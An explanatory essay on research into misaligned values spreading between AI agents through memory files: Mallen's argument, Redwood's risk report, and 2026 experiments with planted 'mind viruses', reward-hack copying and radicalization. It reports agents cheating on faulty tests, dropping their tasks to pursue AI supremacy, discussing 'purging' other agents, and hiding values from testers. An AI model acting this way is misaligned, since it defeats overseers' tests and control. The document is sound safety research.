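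Mallen's central argument is that values which seek long-term influence are especially likely to spread, and that many such values are dangerous. Most of an AI's preferences give it no reason to influence later instances. If it likes short sentences, it can just write them. But if it wants to change how the world goes over the coming years, it will do better if later instances want the same thing, so it has a reason to persuade them.

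This avoids the main problem with Ceruti's argument, because the AI that holds the value deliberately passes it on instead of waiting for someone to copy what it happens to display. But this accounts only for the AI that writes the note. Later instances still have to find the note and be persuaded by it, which may not happen. A dull but useful tip about where to file reports might spread much further than a manifesto, because every instance that reads it has a reason to keep it.

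Testing before deployment could miss the problem, partly because the value may be very rare at first. Suppose one session in 100,000 leads the AI to take up the welfare cause. A developer who tests 10,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Ten million sessions in deployment would produce about a hundred cases, and in each one the AI could leave a note for many later sessions.

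Giving the model a large, realistic set of memories during testing might not solve this. In a real deployment, the model reads notes from earlier sessions, keeps some and adds more, so the surviving notes have been selected over many sessions. Mallen points out that testers may be able to match the size of the eventual memory but not the history that produces it. This is a more specific mechanism for the delayed failure Kokotajlo described in 2020, in which AI systems seem aligned until people deploy them widely.

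A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* thought that selection among written memories would be weaker and more benign than selection in training. The commenter argued that whatever makes power-seeking values easy to arrive at in deployment would probably do the same in training, so if those values had not appeared by the end of training, they were unlikely to appear later. The commenter also expected notes that spread quickly to outcompete notes that served a long-term plan, since a plan that takes six months to succeed goes through few rounds of selection. In the near term, the commenter thought, the memes that spread would more likely be sloppy work or reward hacking, which means passing a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended.

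The reply was that deployment gives an AI more reason to think ahead. Almost nothing it does in a training exercise matters once the exercise ends, but in deployment, later instances may continue its project, so an AI that cares about the project has a reason to protect its influence over those instances. The commenter agreed that long-term thinking was more natural in deployment, but still thought that scheming was unlikely to spread as long as memories were in plain text. This position seems better supported for text memories, because a note has to influence a model whose parameters it cannot change. The argument is weaker if developers keep training a model on its own experiences during deployment.

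Mallen described the risk as "currently speculative: we haven't seen clear concrete examples of it" and did not know whether such values would spread through stored notes, shared files or continued training. The countermeasures in the post mostly involve monitoring an AI's memories and behavior throughout deployment and limiting how much its instances share.

Redwood Research was more worried a year later. Its *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) calls this spread the most plausible near-term route to AI systems that consistently work against their developers. It still rates that outcome as quite unlikely for the systems of the time, because they were unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. As an example of a trait that did spread in deployment, it cites Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a period often called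 itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Grok did this publicly, whereas an AI with the values Mallen described would have a reason to hide them.

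## Experiments of 2026: ideas and habits spreading between AI agents

In 2026 several research groups planted ideas or bad habits in AI agents and checked whether other agents adopted them. The most detailed study of how ideas spread is *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026). Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellows program. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on, so a mind virus is a kind of meme. They cite Mallen's 2025 post but not Kokotajlo's, so their reference list gives no evidence that his question influenced them.

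### Six agents on a coding project

The first setting was a small software project with six agents. Five had ordinary instructions, a shared workspace and their own memory files. The sixth was instructed to hold an ideology and spread it, and could only send messages. Two of the ideologies, love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly benign. The harmful ones were the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over people.

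The researchers had a language model write many versions of the sixth agent's instructions, then kept and varied the ones that spread best. The results therefore show what a well-selected message can do, but they are little evidence of how often such messages would arise on their own.

At the end of each run, the five agents learned that they were about to lose everything except their memory files, and got one last turn to write in them. Another language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that retold a story about whales and passed it on scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause independently, for example by proposing ways to protect whales.

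This is a demanding test of conviction but a poor measure of spread, because someone who forwards a chain letter out of politeness keeps it going as well as a believer does. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried two other methods. Judging the full record of each run gave noisy results, and questioning the agents afterwards confused some of them.

The benign ideologies generally spread more readily than the harmful ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread with all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents didn't write it in their memory files, apparently because they lacked the skill. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because the researchers had developed the harmful messages on Gemini, and some of the other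 models might have been susceptible to messages developed on them. Haiku's resistance is better established, since the researchers first tried to develop harmful messages on it and failed every time.

Some infected agents did more than write notes. A group running on Haiku wrote code for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. Agents running on Gemini dropped their assigned work to pursue AI supremacy and often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not converted. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of twenty runs, an agent sent commands to the cloud system hosting it, but they did no real damage.

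In another version, the planted sixth agent could reach only one of the other five, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. Few of the rest adopted it. So the planted agent had been doing much of the spreading itself, and the experiment did not show whether an idea could spread widely without it.

### Spread and drift along a chain

The second setting removed the original source after the first step. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then lost all memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. One file, the identity file, described the agent's character and aims, and its text became part of the agent's instructions at the start of every session. An agent that had picked up the idea then met a new agent, and the process repeated along the chain.

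In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected if its files contained something likely to make it pass a message on, even if the message had changed. Separately, they asked the agents questions designed to bring out the original ideology. Some ideas kept spreading for ten meetings while the ideology faded. A message about American dominance turned into one about agents' dependence on a certain kind of computer system. All that remained of a call for AI rights was the practice of treating the next agent as real.

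The message drifted mainly because agents put it in their own words, as in a game of telephone, and blended it with the helpful character already described in their identity files. Whether the idea "survived" therefore depends on whether infection means passing something on or still believing the original. Both matter to a developer, who could stop worrying about an idea that had become harmless but could not assume that the idea spreading this month would be the same next month.

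Ideas kept their content best when agents copied them word for word, so the old objection that memes are copied inaccurately still applies when AI agents paraphrase.

The researchers also planted "action" viruses, which asked agents to do something specific, such as create a file advertising a cryptocurrency. In chains of twenty meetings, altered versions appeared, and for at least two of the four viruses, some of these spread better than the original. This is a small example of copying, variation and selection, the three things Dawkins thought evolution needed. It was easier to observe because the researchers erased every file except the identity file between meetings, so only that file could carry the virus.

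In the tests of action viruses, a host with the virus in its identity file infected the next agent in 55 percent of attempts. When the virus was only in other files, the rate was 17 percent, mainly because the host never brought it up.

These rates determine how many meetings an idea needs in order to spread. Let *p* be the probability that a host infects a newcomer when they meet, and *m* the number of newcomers each host meets. On average each host produces *pm* new hosts, so the number of new hosts grows from one step to the next if

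$$pm > 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad m > \frac{1}{p}.$$

For the identity file, 1/0.55 is about 1.8, so two meetings per host are enough to keep the virus spreading. For other files, 1/0.17 is about 5.9, so it takes six. Suppose there are 100 hosts at first and every host meets three newcomers. With the virus in identity files, the first step adds 165 agents, the second about 272, and the fifth about 1,200. With the virus in other files, the first step adds 51 agents and the fifth only three or four. This assumes that *p* stays the same and that hosts keep meeting uninfected agents, which would happen less often as the virus spread.

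If agents passed on an idea in 55 percent of meetings, it would die out in a test where each agent met one other but spread in a deployment where each met three. This is the kind of delayed failure that Kokotajlo described to Filan.

### What limited the spread

Adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to the agents' identity files stopped the action viruses completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to develop viruses that could get past the warning, but none of the more than 150 versions they tested on Haiku spread beyond the first new agent. A warned agent often persuaded the infected one to remove the virus from its files.

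Having a task also helped limit the spread, mostly because infected agents became absorbed in their coding work and forgot to mention the virus. Agents with a blank identity file and no task were the easiest to infect. Agents told they were on a social network trusted messages less and caught the virus less often.

Capability alone did not protect a model. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action viruses as the smaller Haiku, but Sonnet 4.6 refused to cooperate even when the virus was in its own identity file, and warned the other agent.

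The chain may have made spreading too easy because it put two agents in direct contact with little else to do. So the researchers built a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a virus had to spread through public posts. Some posts infected one agent, but the posts that agent then wrote were too diluted to infect another. The one partial success used an installation script that overwrote the reading agent's identity file, which is closer to an ordinary computer virus than to persuasion. The replica was much smaller than the real network, and its posts did not change while an agent was reading, so these results don't show whether a virus could spread on Moltbook itself.

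The evidence from Moltbook supports the same conclusion, though. After removing one large spam campaign, the researchers had about 700,000 posts, of which roughly 2,000 were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. In nearly every case, a handful of accounts wrote most of the related posts, and activity died down soon after they stopped. The closest to an exception was a mock religion about crabs. Other agents posted about it more freely and continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but it was also popular among people, who may have directed their agents to it. The researchers concluded that probably no mind virus had succeeded on Moltbook.

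### The "viral persona"

Many of the planted messages, and the agents that adopted them, shared an odd style. Whether the subject was whales or German supremacy, they mentioned resonance, echoes, consciousness and surviving memory loss, and described agents as "nodes" in a science-fiction network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona".

The style came largely from what language models write when someone asks them for a self-spreading idea, rather than from selection for messages that spread well. When the researchers asked the same model for new messages and did no selection, most of the themes were about as common as among the selected ones. Consciousness and persistence, for instance, appeared in 96 percent of the unselected messages and 99 percent of the selected ones.

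Removing the themes may still help somewhat. Harmful messages usually spread less well after the researchers removed them, though some messages without the themes still spread well. In two open models, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the style. Strengthening this pattern made the models contact other agents more often, but it may also have included a general tendency to share.

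The persona illustrates Sperber's objection to memes, since two agents may both talk about resonance without one having copied the other.

### Copying a cheat

A commenter on Mallen's post expected sloppy work and reward hacking to spread before any scheme for power. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The paper cites *Mind Viruses* but not Kokotajlo.

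Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but some cheating began without a planted example. When the instructions merely mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there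 was anything to copy.

Agents may have copied the cheat because they took the label "accepted" to mean that cheating was allowed, or because they learned a method from it that they would not have thought of. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so permission mattered. But 68 percent is still high, and when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

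To test whether the habit lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 percent against 32.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and submissions were unlabeled. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This gap may overstate the effect of copying, because some problems probably made cheating more likely than others, so cheaters would tend to have cheating neighbors even if nobody copied. When the networks moved to a second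 problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But this doesn't show that Claude models in general don't copy cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of cheat and found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in up to 85 percent of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. On hard problems, the cheating sometimes continued through several agents after the original cheater had left.

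### Role-play, obedience or a change of goals

The AI agents in these experiments may have changed their goals, as Kokotajlo had imagined, but they may also have been playing a character that the text suggested or following the instructions in front of them.

Role-play is hardest to rule out in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played 3,309 characters based on answers to an American survey. A second agent then tried to make one of each character's beliefs more extreme. It had more effect on beliefs the character already considered important than on trivial ones, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Related beliefs shifted too. This fits Filan's suggestion that memes do better in some minds than in others, though trivial beliefs are probably hard to make extreme in any mind.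 And since the model was told to play a person, the results may reflect the model's prediction of how such a person would react.

Obedience explains much of what *Mind Viruses* reports. The agents were told to follow their identity files, and the viruses spread much better from those files than from others. Some agents running on Gemini did as the planted message asked and wrote programs to preserve the idea of AI supremacy, which can look like an agent protecting its goal.

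A change of goals would show in new situations, where neither the character nor the instructions settled what to do. There is some evidence of such a change. When the researchers asked an agent infected with the AI welfare idea for tips on retiring some outdated AI agents, it said it was not the right one to advise them. The agents enthusiastic about whales came up with their own projects. But the changes seem shallow. Warned agents could talk infected ones out of a virus, and the cheating mostly failed to carry over through notes. Neither study changed any model's parameters, so an agent that lost its conversation and its files would go back to how it was.

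In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that later agents sometimes took up goals that an earlier agent had left in written memory, as Mallen had feared.

Under any of these interpretations, the text changed what the agents did. Identical agents with the same task behaved differently depending on what they had read, and if an agent deletes someone's files while playing a role, the files are still deleted. The interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens next. An obedient agent should stop when its developer removes the text or tells the agent to ignore it, while an agent with a new goal might hide the text or copy it somewhere else.

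Much of the cheating is also compatible with the highly-capable-agent view. An agent that wants its work accepted, and learns from the record that cheats get accepted, has changed its beliefs about how to succeed but kept the same goal. Telling whether an agent's goal had changed would require giving it a reason to drop the idea and seeing whether it held on to it. Stronger models have appeared since *Mind Viruses*, and they might be better at spotting a planted idea or at acting on one they had adopted.
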